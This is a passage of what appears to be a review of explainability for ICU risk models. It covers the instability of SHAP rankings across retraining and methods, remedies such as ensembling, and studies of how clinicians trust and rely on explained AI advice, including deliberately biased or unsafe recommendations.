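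The proof depends mainly on this assumption, so its practical relevance depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when the correlated inputs are interchangeable in the data and training is random and treats them alike. Blood pressures are not perfectly interchangeable, so in real records one of them might always rank higher. The definition of stability is also strict, since a single model with the opposite order violates it. A developer therefore needs to know the flip rate, which is the share of models that put a pair in the less common order and cannot exceed 50%.

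The researchers measured flip rates on a public dataset of 569 breast tumour samples with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, not on intensive care records. They trained 50 boosted-tree models with different seeds and ranked the measurements by SHAP. The largest perimeter and the largest area had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, so their order was nearly random. Once boosted trees have used one of two such variables, only about 4% of the other's variance (1 − 0.98²) is new information, so whichever variable the early trees split on gets most of the SHAP importance.

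Correlated variables can still have a stable ranking. Another pair in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one variable was clearly more important.

Each seed also changed the training and test samples, so the 48% may overstate the effect of the seed alone. Of the 435 pairs of variables, 162 had flip rates above 10%. When the researchers kept the training and test samples fixed, the number fell to 102.

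Neural networks were less stable, with 380 unstable pairs. Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times to find out whether KernelSHAP's sampling was responsible. Only 47 pairs were unstable, and perimeter and area never changed places, although they had a flip rate of 40% across retrained networks. Most of the instability therefore came from training. The researchers also tested boosted trees on 77 public datasets. In 52 of these, including six of the nine related to healthcare, at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%.

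### Retrained models and individual patients

Retraining can change the predictions for individual patients as well as the rankings of variables. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained each of their models ten times on outpatient records from Stanford, changing only the random seed. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the order of the patients by risk changed. For diabetes-related admissions, Kendall's correlation between runs averaged 0.59 for a neural network and 0.91 for logistic regression. These admissions were very rare, with 701 in about five million training examples. For emergency admissions in general, the network's correlation was 0.93.

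Retraining can also change an intensive care model's predictions for individual patients. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 recurrent networks on MIMIC-III that differed only in their random seeds. The networks' AUROC for mortality was 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003, but the highest and lowest predicted risks for a single patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. With each network's alarm threshold set to detect 70% of deaths, the alarm decisions matched for some patients and were sharply split for others.

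Such a patient's explanation must change too, because SHAP attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline. With a baseline of 0.13, they total 0.07 if one network predicts a risk of 0.20, and 0.57 if another predicts 0.70. But explanations can differ even when predictions are stable, as with models A and B.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives more direct evidence that retrained networks rely on different information. The researchers altered the time of day and the mix of laboratory tests in the records given to two networks that predicted kidney injury and differed only in their random seeds. In one comparison of afternoon records, the change reversed 809 decisions by one network and 929 by the other, counting both directions, but only 287 reversals were the same. The networks apparently depended on the timing and ordering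 of tests in different ways.

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, compared SHAP rankings across small neural networks trained on bootstrap samples, which draw patients from the original data with replacement. One dataset came from the Framingham study of heart disease, with 4,434 people and six inputs: sex, age, systolic pressure, diastolic pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. The two blood pressures ranked first and second in one network but at the bottom in some others. A developer with only the first network would have reported blood pressure as the main predictor. These are not intensive care data, and the networks received single values instead of hourly series.

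Translating a network into concepts does not necessarily make its explanations consistent across retraining. Yeo and colleagues found similar variables in 77% of matched concepts after retraining, but *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21% of the features in a middle layer reappeared across three seeds.

### Other explanation methods and other hospitals

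Explanation methods also disagree about which variables predict deterioration. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues compared three methods in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, using data from ordinary wards of a Brisbane hospital. The models predicted a red-flag alert within eight hours.

| Place | SHAP | LASSO weights | Deep Taylor Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
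| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic pressure | Systolic pressure, times measured | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Breathing rate, times measured | Number of recorded vital signs |
| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic pressure | Oxygen saturation |

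Only oxygen saturation appears on all three lists. The Jaccard index is 0.25 for SHAP and LASSO, 0.25 for SHAP and Deep Taylor, and 0.11 for LASSO and Deep Taylor. Part of the disagreement comes from counting each summary of a vital sign as a separate variable. If all summaries of the same vital sign count as one, the index for SHAP and LASSO rises to 0.50.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because the methods seem to explain different models. For example, the LASSO weights belong to a logistic regression, while Deep Taylor Decomposition requires a neural network. The earlier Brisbane study by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues is more informative because it applied SHAP and Deep Taylor to the same network. The share of correctly predicted alerts in which an administrative variable ranked first differed by about 10 percentage points between the two methods,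 so they must have ranked different variables first in at least that share of those alerts.

Switching explanation methods does not solve the problem of unstable training either. In the breast tumour data, permutation importance was less stable than SHAP, and 97% of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance.

Evidence from different hospitals is mixed. Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021), in *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, trained the same type of network separately on MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU. Breathing rate was the most important of seven vital signs in eICU but second to last in both MIMIC databases. The researchers suggest that this difference may be due to how breathing rate was measured. Nurses verified it about once an hour at the MIMIC hospital, while monitors at the eICU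 hospitals recorded it automatically up to 20 times an hour, and the researchers took the median.

The laboratory rankings agreed much better. Platelet count, urea and glucose were the top three of 16 tests in all three databases, and creatinine, albumin and potassium were the bottom three. The two MIMIC databases come from the same hospital, so agreement with eICU is the stronger evidence. Creatinine's low rank may only reflect its overlap with urea.

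*A hybrid modeling framework for generalizable and interpretable predictions of ICU mortality* (Samadi, Guzman-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) reports consistent explanations across five German hospitals, where mortality among the patients studied ranged from 23% to 64%. The model uses diagnosis codes instead of hourly measurements and has a fixed structure with separate parts for kidney, liver and lung failure, infections and mental disorders. The researchers trained it at one hospital and tested it at the other four, so the result shows that one model's explanations carry over to new patients, but it doesn't show that a model trained at another hospital would give the same explanations.

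### Remedies and their costs

Stability selection is a remedy for sparse linear models. The developer fits LASSO to many random halves of the data and calculates how often each variable keeps a nonzero weight:

π_j = (number of fits in which w_j ≠ 0) / (number of fits).

Only variables that LASSO selects in more than a chosen share of fits, such as 60%, stay in the final list. This removes variables selected by chance, but it can also remove important variables that are correlated with each other. If LASSO selects mean blood pressure in 40 of 100 fits, systolic in 35 and diastolic in 25, none reaches 60%, even though every fit included one of the three.

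The TimeNet classifiers have the opposite problem. Each variable has 180 weights, so nearly every variable might keep at least one in every fit, and the developer would first need to add a group penalty. At 30 minutes per classifier, 100 fits for each of the 25 phenotypes would also take 1,250 hours, though keeping α fixed would shorten this.

Grouping correlated variables combines their attributions, so the result doesn't depend on how a model divides the contribution among them. For a patient with a blood pressure of 90/60 and a baseline of 120/75, mean pressure contributes −6 to the score in model A, while systolic and diastolic pressure contribute −3 each in model B. The group's attribution is −6 in both models, although the individual attributions differ. However, a grouped explanation doesn't show how much each of the three pressures contributed. The developer also has to decide which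 variables belong together, and a group based only on correlation may have no clinical meaning.

For models whose rankings vary between seeds, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP importance scores of many retrained models. The number of models required for a flip rate of 5% is approximately

M = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the average difference between two variables' importance scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For the perimeter and area of the breast tumour nuclei, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. The table shows how often averages of different sizes put the pair in the opposite order.

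| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The final 0% is probably weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it looks. The researchers had only 50 models, so if they drew each average without repeats, every average of 50 used the same models and the ranking could not flip. Most pairs are easier to separate than this one and need far fewer models.

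An averaged ranking describes what the training procedure usually produces, but a hospital runs one particular model, which may rank the variables differently. The hospital could instead use the average prediction of all the models. Shapley values are additive, so the average of each patient's signed attributions across the models explains the averaged prediction exactly. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues found that averaging ten networks also raised Kendall's correlation for patients at risk of emergency admission from 0.93 to 0.98, with no change in AUROC. Averaging ten networks requires ten times as much training, as well as more memory and storage.

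Matijevic and Yau argue that an ensemble is hard to interpret because its members use the variables differently, so they train a single network with an extra penalty for predictions that differ from those of 100 networks trained on bootstrap samples. In the Framingham data, this reduced the average distance to the median bootstrap prediction from 0.088 to 0.057. Training takes about as much computation as an ensemble, but the hospital only has to run one network.

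It is less clear that this method stabilises explanations. For Framingham, the SHAP values of the stabilised and ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.965 according to the paper's abstract, but 0.923 according to its results section. For a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, the closest of the three to intensive care, the correlation was only 0.529. These figures compare one stabilised network with one ordinary network, so they don't show whether a second stabilised network would give the same ranking as the first.

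A developer can also report ties instead of forcing an order. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models and calculating

Z = |average difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M).

Two variables count as tied under this approach if Z is below 1.96. In artificial data, a related method that ranked two variables only if their confidence intervals did not overlap had flip rates of 0.2–3.1%, but it could order only about 22 of 40 pairs. Ties can also be awkward to present, because lactate may be tied with urea, and urea with age, while age is clearly ahead of lactate.

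If a pair passes the test, the order of its averages is fairly certain, but a single model may not reproduce it. The paper's formula for a single model's flip rate is approximately Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair that only just passes with 25 models would therefore still have a flip rate of about 35%, so a hospital that runs one model should report the flip rate as well as the ties.

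### Differences between tasks need a baseline

Retraining, like resampling the patients, provides a baseline for comparing tasks. Suppose the top-ten lists for septicaemia and kidney failure share seven variables. If two models trained for septicaemia also share only seven, the lists give little evidence that the tasks differ. If retrained septicaemia models usually share nine, the tasks probably differ.

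To test this, a developer could train five models for each task and compare the average overlap between rankings from the same task with the average overlap between rankings from different tasks. There are 126 ways to divide the ten rankings into two groups of five. If dividing them by task gives a larger gap between the two averages than any other division, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. All the models need the same candidate inputs. Resampling the patients for each run would account for variation in the data as well as in training.

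Two tasks in a multi-task network share most of their features, so their rankings may resemble each other more than either resembles its own ranking after retraining. The developer should therefore take the septicaemia ranking from one training run and the kidney failure ranking from another.

The intensive care studies described here provide only part of this comparison. Xu and colleagues compared eight targets but kept the model fixed when they resampled the patients, so their overlap figures exclude variation from retraining. Yeo and colleagues did retrain, but they measured reproducibility only for mortality. Na Pattalung and colleagues trained five models per database and averaged their SHAP values, so there is no published retraining baseline for the difference in breathing rate between hospitals. Dusenberry and colleagues used the right design, training networks repeatedly for both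 mortality and diagnoses on MIMIC-III, but they compared predictions instead of variable rankings.

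## What intensive care clinicians say about explanations

A ranking that changes with retraining or with the explanation method is a problem for developers, but how much it matters to clinicians depends on how they use explanations. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care group imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about.

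The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables lay behind a prediction, for the individual patient and patients in general, so that they could compare these with their own reasoning. They also asked how certain the model was, what change in the patient had led to the alarm and what information the model lacked. They would accept an imperfect model if they understood why it fell short. When time was short, they had little interest in examples of similar patients, another common form of explanation. Most of the ten clinicians already knew about clinical machine learning or did research on it, so their views may not be typical.

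Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held group interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an ICU in Bristol for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*. The participants wanted trends instead of single values and a short summary, perhaps by organ system, that they could click for more detail. They also mentioned information that a model may not have, such as how the patient looks from the end of the bed. One nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is abnormal for some patients. An attribution that uses the population median as its baseline would not show this.

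One of the Bristol doctors was uncomfortable with a system that recommended actions and preferred to see the supporting data. The doctor also worried that a list of three options would stop people from thinking of a fourth.

Nurses and doctors may want different amounts of detail. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed four ICU doctors and four ICU nurses a mock-up of a tool that recommends ventilator settings. The main screen showed the system's certainty and warnings about unusual input values, and another screen ranked the variables. Both groups liked the main screen. The doctors also found the ranking useful, but the nurses doubted they would use it in their daily work.

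Both groups read the ranking correctly, but one doctor asked, "Which consequences should be drawn?" The doctors also saw simple if-then rules that approximated the model. Three of the four found the rules understandable and visually appealing, but all four thought them unsuitable for clinical work, partly because they could create a false sense of security. These doctors had helped develop the tool, which may have made them more alert to this risk.

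### Two explanations for one correct alert

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, tested how clinicians respond when explanation methods disagree. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian ICUs about explanations of a model from the Queensland research on red-flag alerts. For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm as the top factor, while the other left it out of its top three. For another patient, both methods included the trigger but ranked it differently. The model's prediction was correct for both patients.

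Rahman and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was not a major concern as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 clinicians said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and that they would consider it alongside other information. Both lists of factors could therefore lead to the same action. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said different explanations could support the same decision. Three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. These numbers count only the clinicians who raised each point, and others might have agreed if asked.

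This tolerance for disagreement depends on the alert being correct, but a nurse at the bedside does not yet know whether it is. The scenarios did not include a false alarm with two conflicting explanations, which would be a harder test. Tonekaboni and colleagues had proposed that explanations should change when the patient's condition changes, but not when developers alter the model's design. The Australian interviews suggest that clinicians may not mind if an explanation does not meet this standard. They may not even notice, because a hospital tool would usually show only one method's list.

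The clinicians also expected explanations to matter less as they gained experience with a tool. Eleven said their trust would depend on experience, including repeated use and accurate predictions. This is a forecast, since none of them had used an AI-based decision tool at work and the researchers did not follow them over time. Personal experience can also mislead, because a tool whose alerts are correct only 35% of the time still has about a 12% chance of getting at least half of its first 20 alerts right.

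### Preferred displays and understood displays

Clinicians sometimes prefer a display other than the one they understand best. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* summarises a University of Manchester study of a model that predicts whether a patient will need intubation within the next hour. The researchers showed SHAP values in three ways to 206 clinicians recruited through an online survey platform. A force plot shows which contributions raise or lower the predicted risk, a bar chart shows the size of the contributions, and a heatmap combines them with the measured values over time.

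| Display | Correct answers to comprehension questions | Clinicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Heatmap | 76% | about 55% |

The heatmap was the most popular display and had the highest ratings for usefulness and ease of use, but clinicians made three times as many errors with it as with the force plot. They saw each display only briefly, so they might make fewer errors with practice. The summary reports an overall average of 78% correct, which does not match the unweighted average of the three scores, 86%.

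The heatmap's popularity may also have little to do with SHAP. It was the only display that showed the patient's measurements and the attributions together, and clinicians elsewhere have asked for trends. Testing a fourth display with only the measurements would have shown how much the attributions added.

Designers can also make a ranking easier to read by grouping related variables. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (2020) presents a display that ranks these groups and shows the individual variables on request. The display also describes trends in words, for example that creatinine has risen since its lowest value, and shows a baseline risk beside the patient's predicted risk.

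Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared attributions with counterfactuals and rules. A counterfactual shows what changes to the record would bring the patient's risk below a threshold, and a rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the risk above it. The model was a recurrent network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from critical care and hospital medicine rated explanations for five patients on a scale from −2 to 2. They also listed the five variables they considered most important and could revise the list after each explanation.

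| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased my trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of variables | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored best on every measure, but the differences were small. When the researchers asked about each type again at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Most clinicians (77%) wanted to see only the most important variables, and 46% wanted more than one type of explanation. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views did not change.

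### Questions that a ranking leaves open

Clinicians like attributions, but a ranking may not tell them everything they want to know. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for ICU patients with sepsis, includes 64 studies that report explanations. Most of the explanations describe the model in general, and few of the studies show how the explanations would change what a clinician does. The table compares four questions from the interviews with what a ranking provides.

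| Clinician's question | What a variable ranking provides | What else the clinician needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why this patient? | The inputs behind the score, if the ranking is local | Measured values, the patient's usual values and history |
| Why now? | Little, if it adds up contributions over the whole stay | Trends and changes since the last prediction |
| What should I do? | No answer | An examination and evidence about causes and treatments |
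| When does the model fail? | No answer | Certainty, missing inputs and accuracy in similar patients |

An invented example shows why even a local ranking may not explain a new alarm. The baseline risk is 0.10.

| Input | Contribution at 10:00 | Contribution at 11:00 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Lactate | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Predicted risk | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 |

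Age ranks first at 11:00, but the whole increase comes from blood pressure. Tonekaboni and colleagues use age as an example of an important variable that is not worth highlighting if clinicians would act the same way for patients of any age. Displaying the changes in the last column would be more useful. FIT, which scores observations by how far they explain a shift in the prediction, addresses a similar question. However, attributions from some methods change greatly between time steps, so displaying changes could also show a lot of noise.

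Choosing an action requires knowledge of causes, which attributions don't provide. Counterfactuals can be misleading, even though they may look more practical. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the patient's predicted risk would fall below the threshold if heart rate, breathing rate and inspired oxygen concentration were lower and systolic pressure were higher. Patients who need less oxygen are usually less ill, but reducing oxygen for a patient who needs it could cause harm.

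A ranking also doesn't show when the model is likely to be wrong, because the variables behind a false alarm can look just as sensible as those behind a correct one. Some of the Toronto clinicians suggested showing a prediction only when the model was very certain. This would require well-calibrated certainty scores, meaning that about 90% of predictions marked as 90% certain are correct. Warnings about missing inputs would also help, for example by showing that a glucose value of 128 was a preset number and not a test result.

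### What ratings of trust can establish

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research published up to March 2023 and found only ten studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation, and three found no clear effect. Only one concerned intensive care, and it did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. A newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), had more positive results, with 24 of 33 assessments finding that explanations increased trust or confidence.

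More trust is an improvement only if it helps clinicians tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The table gives invented trust scores out of ten for two displays of a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Predictions | No explanation | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 6.6 |

Display A has the higher average, but only display B helps clinicians recognise errors. A study that used only correct predictions would find no difference between them. Rahman and colleagues' scenarios had this limitation. Brown and colleagues' study had a similar one, because the model rated all five patients as high risk and an expert had checked that they would look high risk to a clinician. Neither study can show whether the explanations made clinicians' trust more accurate.

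Evidence from dermatology suggests that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in a system without making them more selective about when to trust it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations raised clinicians' trust scores by an average of 17.5%, but the average score was nearly the same whether the system reported high confidence (6.95) or low confidence (6.96). Agreement made a much larger difference, with scores averaging 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. Displaying certainty, which intensive care clinicians often request, may therefore not be enough to make them more cautious.

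Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, distinguish trust based on reasoning that resembles the clinician's own from trust based on a model's tested performance. Twelve of the 14 participants in Rahman and colleagues' study said that agreement with their own thinking affected their trust. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute care, 79% of respondents said that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. A familiar ranking of inputs can make clinicians feel that a model reasons as they do, even if the model is flawed. The ranking is least likely to look familiar when the model has detected something the clinician missed, which is when a correct alert is most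 valuable.

Clinicians' ratings are still good evidence about usability. They can show that nurses find a screen too crowded or that doctors want to see trends beside a risk score. Questions with right and wrong answers can show whether clinicians read the display correctly. Researchers have to compare clinicians' trust with the model's accuracy to find out whether it is deserved. They also have to record what clinicians do with both correct and wrong predictions to find out whether reliance is appropriate. Asking clinicians how an explanation affected them is not a reliable substitute, since Nagendran and Festor found in an eye-tracking study that self-reports were a poor guide to how clinicians interact with AI.

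## What explanations change in clinicians' decisions

Researchers can measure reliance by comparing what clinicians decide with and without advice, instead of asking them how the advice affected them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, did this with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor read 16 patient cases on a computer and chose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for each one. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 MIMIC-III patients to recommend these doses for sepsis.

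Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. The table shows how much the doses differed, in either direction, from those that doctors chose for the same patients without advice.

| What the doctor saw | Fluid (ml/h) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case only | – | – | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| The AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
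| The AI's doses and a ranking of variables | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

Doctors differ in their prescribing anyway, so some shift in doses would appear even if they ignored the advice. The shifts were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI's doses, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Adding the ranking made no real difference. Doctors spent about four seconds longer on a case when they had the ranking, which could easily be due to chance, so they probably did not study it closely.

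Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or a simple ranking may be too basic to persuade anyone. Some doctors also commented that the variables in the ranking did not seem physiologically plausible. The doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, with averages of 2.22 out of 5 among trainees and 1.97 among consultants. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice.

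The experiment shows that advice changes prescriptions, but cannot show whether the changes were good, because sepsis has no agreed correct dose and the researchers did not include advice they knew to be wrong. A change of 90 ml/h would count the same whether it was towards a better dose or a harmful one.

### Testing for appropriate reliance

An experiment on appropriate reliance has to include both correct and wrong advice, and clinicians have to see each kind with and without an explanation. If every recommendation comes with an explanation, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

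With all four combinations, the effect of the explanation on clinicians' ability to tell good advice from bad is

(F_correct − F_wrong) with explanation − (F_correct − F_wrong) without,

where F is the share of recommendations that clinicians follow. Suppose that without explanations they follow 80% of correct recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. If explanations raise these shares to 90% and 50%, the effect is zero, because clinicians have become more compliant but no more selective. If the shares are 80% and 25% instead, the effect is 15 percentage points.

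Many studies measure the accuracy of the final decision instead of the share of advice followed. In these studies, a helpful explanation should raise accuracy when the advice is correct or when it is incorrect, without lowering it in the other case. Comparing these decisions with ones made without AI shows whether the advice itself improved accuracy.

### Biased advice about respiratory failure

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used all four combinations. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

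Each participant judged two cases without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard model for three cases and from a deliberately biased model for another three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Accuracy without AI was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points.

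| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model harmed clinicians' decisions much more than the standard model improved them. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval rules out a full recovery, but explanations could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

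These were image explanations, which relate a prediction to the chest X-ray. A doctor may find a ranking of laboratory values easier to check, but the reason Jabbour gave for the failure could apply to both kinds of explanation. University of Michigan e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports her saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. For example, a doctor might see that a model relied on a certain area of the X-ray without realising that this was a sign of bias.

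### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

Doctors were much better at rejecting bad advice in Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The researchers built a simulated intensive care ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a colleague playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. They then saw a recommendation and could revise their choices.

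The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two were unsafe because at least one dose was far too high or too low. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors also had to say whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75 to 91) and 29% of the safe ones (21 to 37). The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion and the 29% doesn't, so 83% is the fairer comparison. By either figure, the doctors were more likely to stop unsafe recommendations than safe ones, although stopping more than a quarter of the safe ones would lose much of the benefit of a good system.

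The researchers also measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

A doctor who planned 100 ml/h, saw a recommendation of 300 ml/h and settled on 150 ml/h has an influence of 0.25. This measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. That may still be consistent with the stopping rates, because a doctor may reject a recommendation as a whole and yet move part of the way towards it. When the recommendation is extreme, a small fraction can be a large change. If the recommendation were 900 ml/h, an influence of 0.25 would add 200 ml/h to the planned dose.

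The doctors saw four explanations with the recommendation: a ranking of the top five variables, the predicted change in short-term mortality, a comparison with other possible doses, and the three most influential training examples. Since no doctor saw the recommendation alone, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped them reject unsafe advice. They might have rejected it just as often without the explanations, from their own knowledge of reasonable doses.

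Eye-tracking gives some indirect evidence of how doctors use explanations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose recordings were usable. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but with only 19 doctors, this difference could be due to chance. The study therefore found no clear sign that doctors looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe, though it could have missed a moderate effect.

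### Automation bias

The eye-tracking study defines automation bias as a tendency to disregard contradictory information, or not look for it, after accepting a computer's answer as correct. The simulated ward produced mixed evidence of this bias. The doctors did not look at the chart or the monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but they usually rejected the unsafe advice.

Other doctors did much worse in an experiment cited in Nagendran and colleagues' prescribing study, where only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. The same paper cites a study of psychiatric drugs in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

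The size of the error may account for some of these differences. An intensive care doctor can recognise a dangerous vasopressor dose without an explanation. A biased estimate of the probability of pneumonia is harder to recognise, because it may be reasonable for many patients. Explanations would be most useful for errors that clinicians can't see, so an experiment that uses only extreme errors is a weak test of explanations. Expertise also matters, since intensive care doctors routinely adjust vasopressors, while general practitioners are not skin specialists.

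### Partial reliance and weak advice

Clinicians can do more than follow or reject a treatment recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating sepsis cases with advice from the AI Clinician. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but did not seem to change how often they agreed with its recommendations.

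The clinicians fell into four groups. Some ignored the AI in every decision, and others accepted at least part of its advice every time. A third group accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole. The rest negotiated, choosing which parts of a recommendation to follow, reject or delay. For example, a clinician might accept the vasopressor dose but wait an hour before giving more fluid. A study that records only agreement or disagreement would misclassify this decision.

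Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested how physicians use advice that is often poor. They first checked an AI system's recommendations for 6,928 sepsis patients, which were better than the original treatment decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice that left the physicians to do different amounts of the reasoning themselves.

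Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, although only 31.8% of the recommendations were optimal. They must therefore have chosen the optimal treatment in at least 36% of the decisions where the recommendation was not optimal. Physicians who saw less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment in 42.9% of decisions.

The simplest and most directive advice led to better decisions than advice that left more to the physician. This does not fit well with the idea that clinicians need more supporting information to resist bad advice. The researchers think that a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their assessment. A definite recommendation may give a physician something specific to disagree with, although the experiment does not show that this explains the better decisions.

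The comparison with 31.8% shows that the physicians did better than the AI, but showing that the AI helped them would require a comparison with physicians who received no advice. The experiment also varied the form of the advice as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of adding an explanation to the same recommendation.

### Explanations of skin diagnoses

The most detailed comparison of correct and wrong advice concerns skin disease. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Each participant saw one of four displays:

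- the prediction and the model's confidence
- the same with a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the model
- the same with similar images that had the predicted diagnosis
- the same with a written explanation by a language model.

The members of the public each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how its advice changed the participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

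| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
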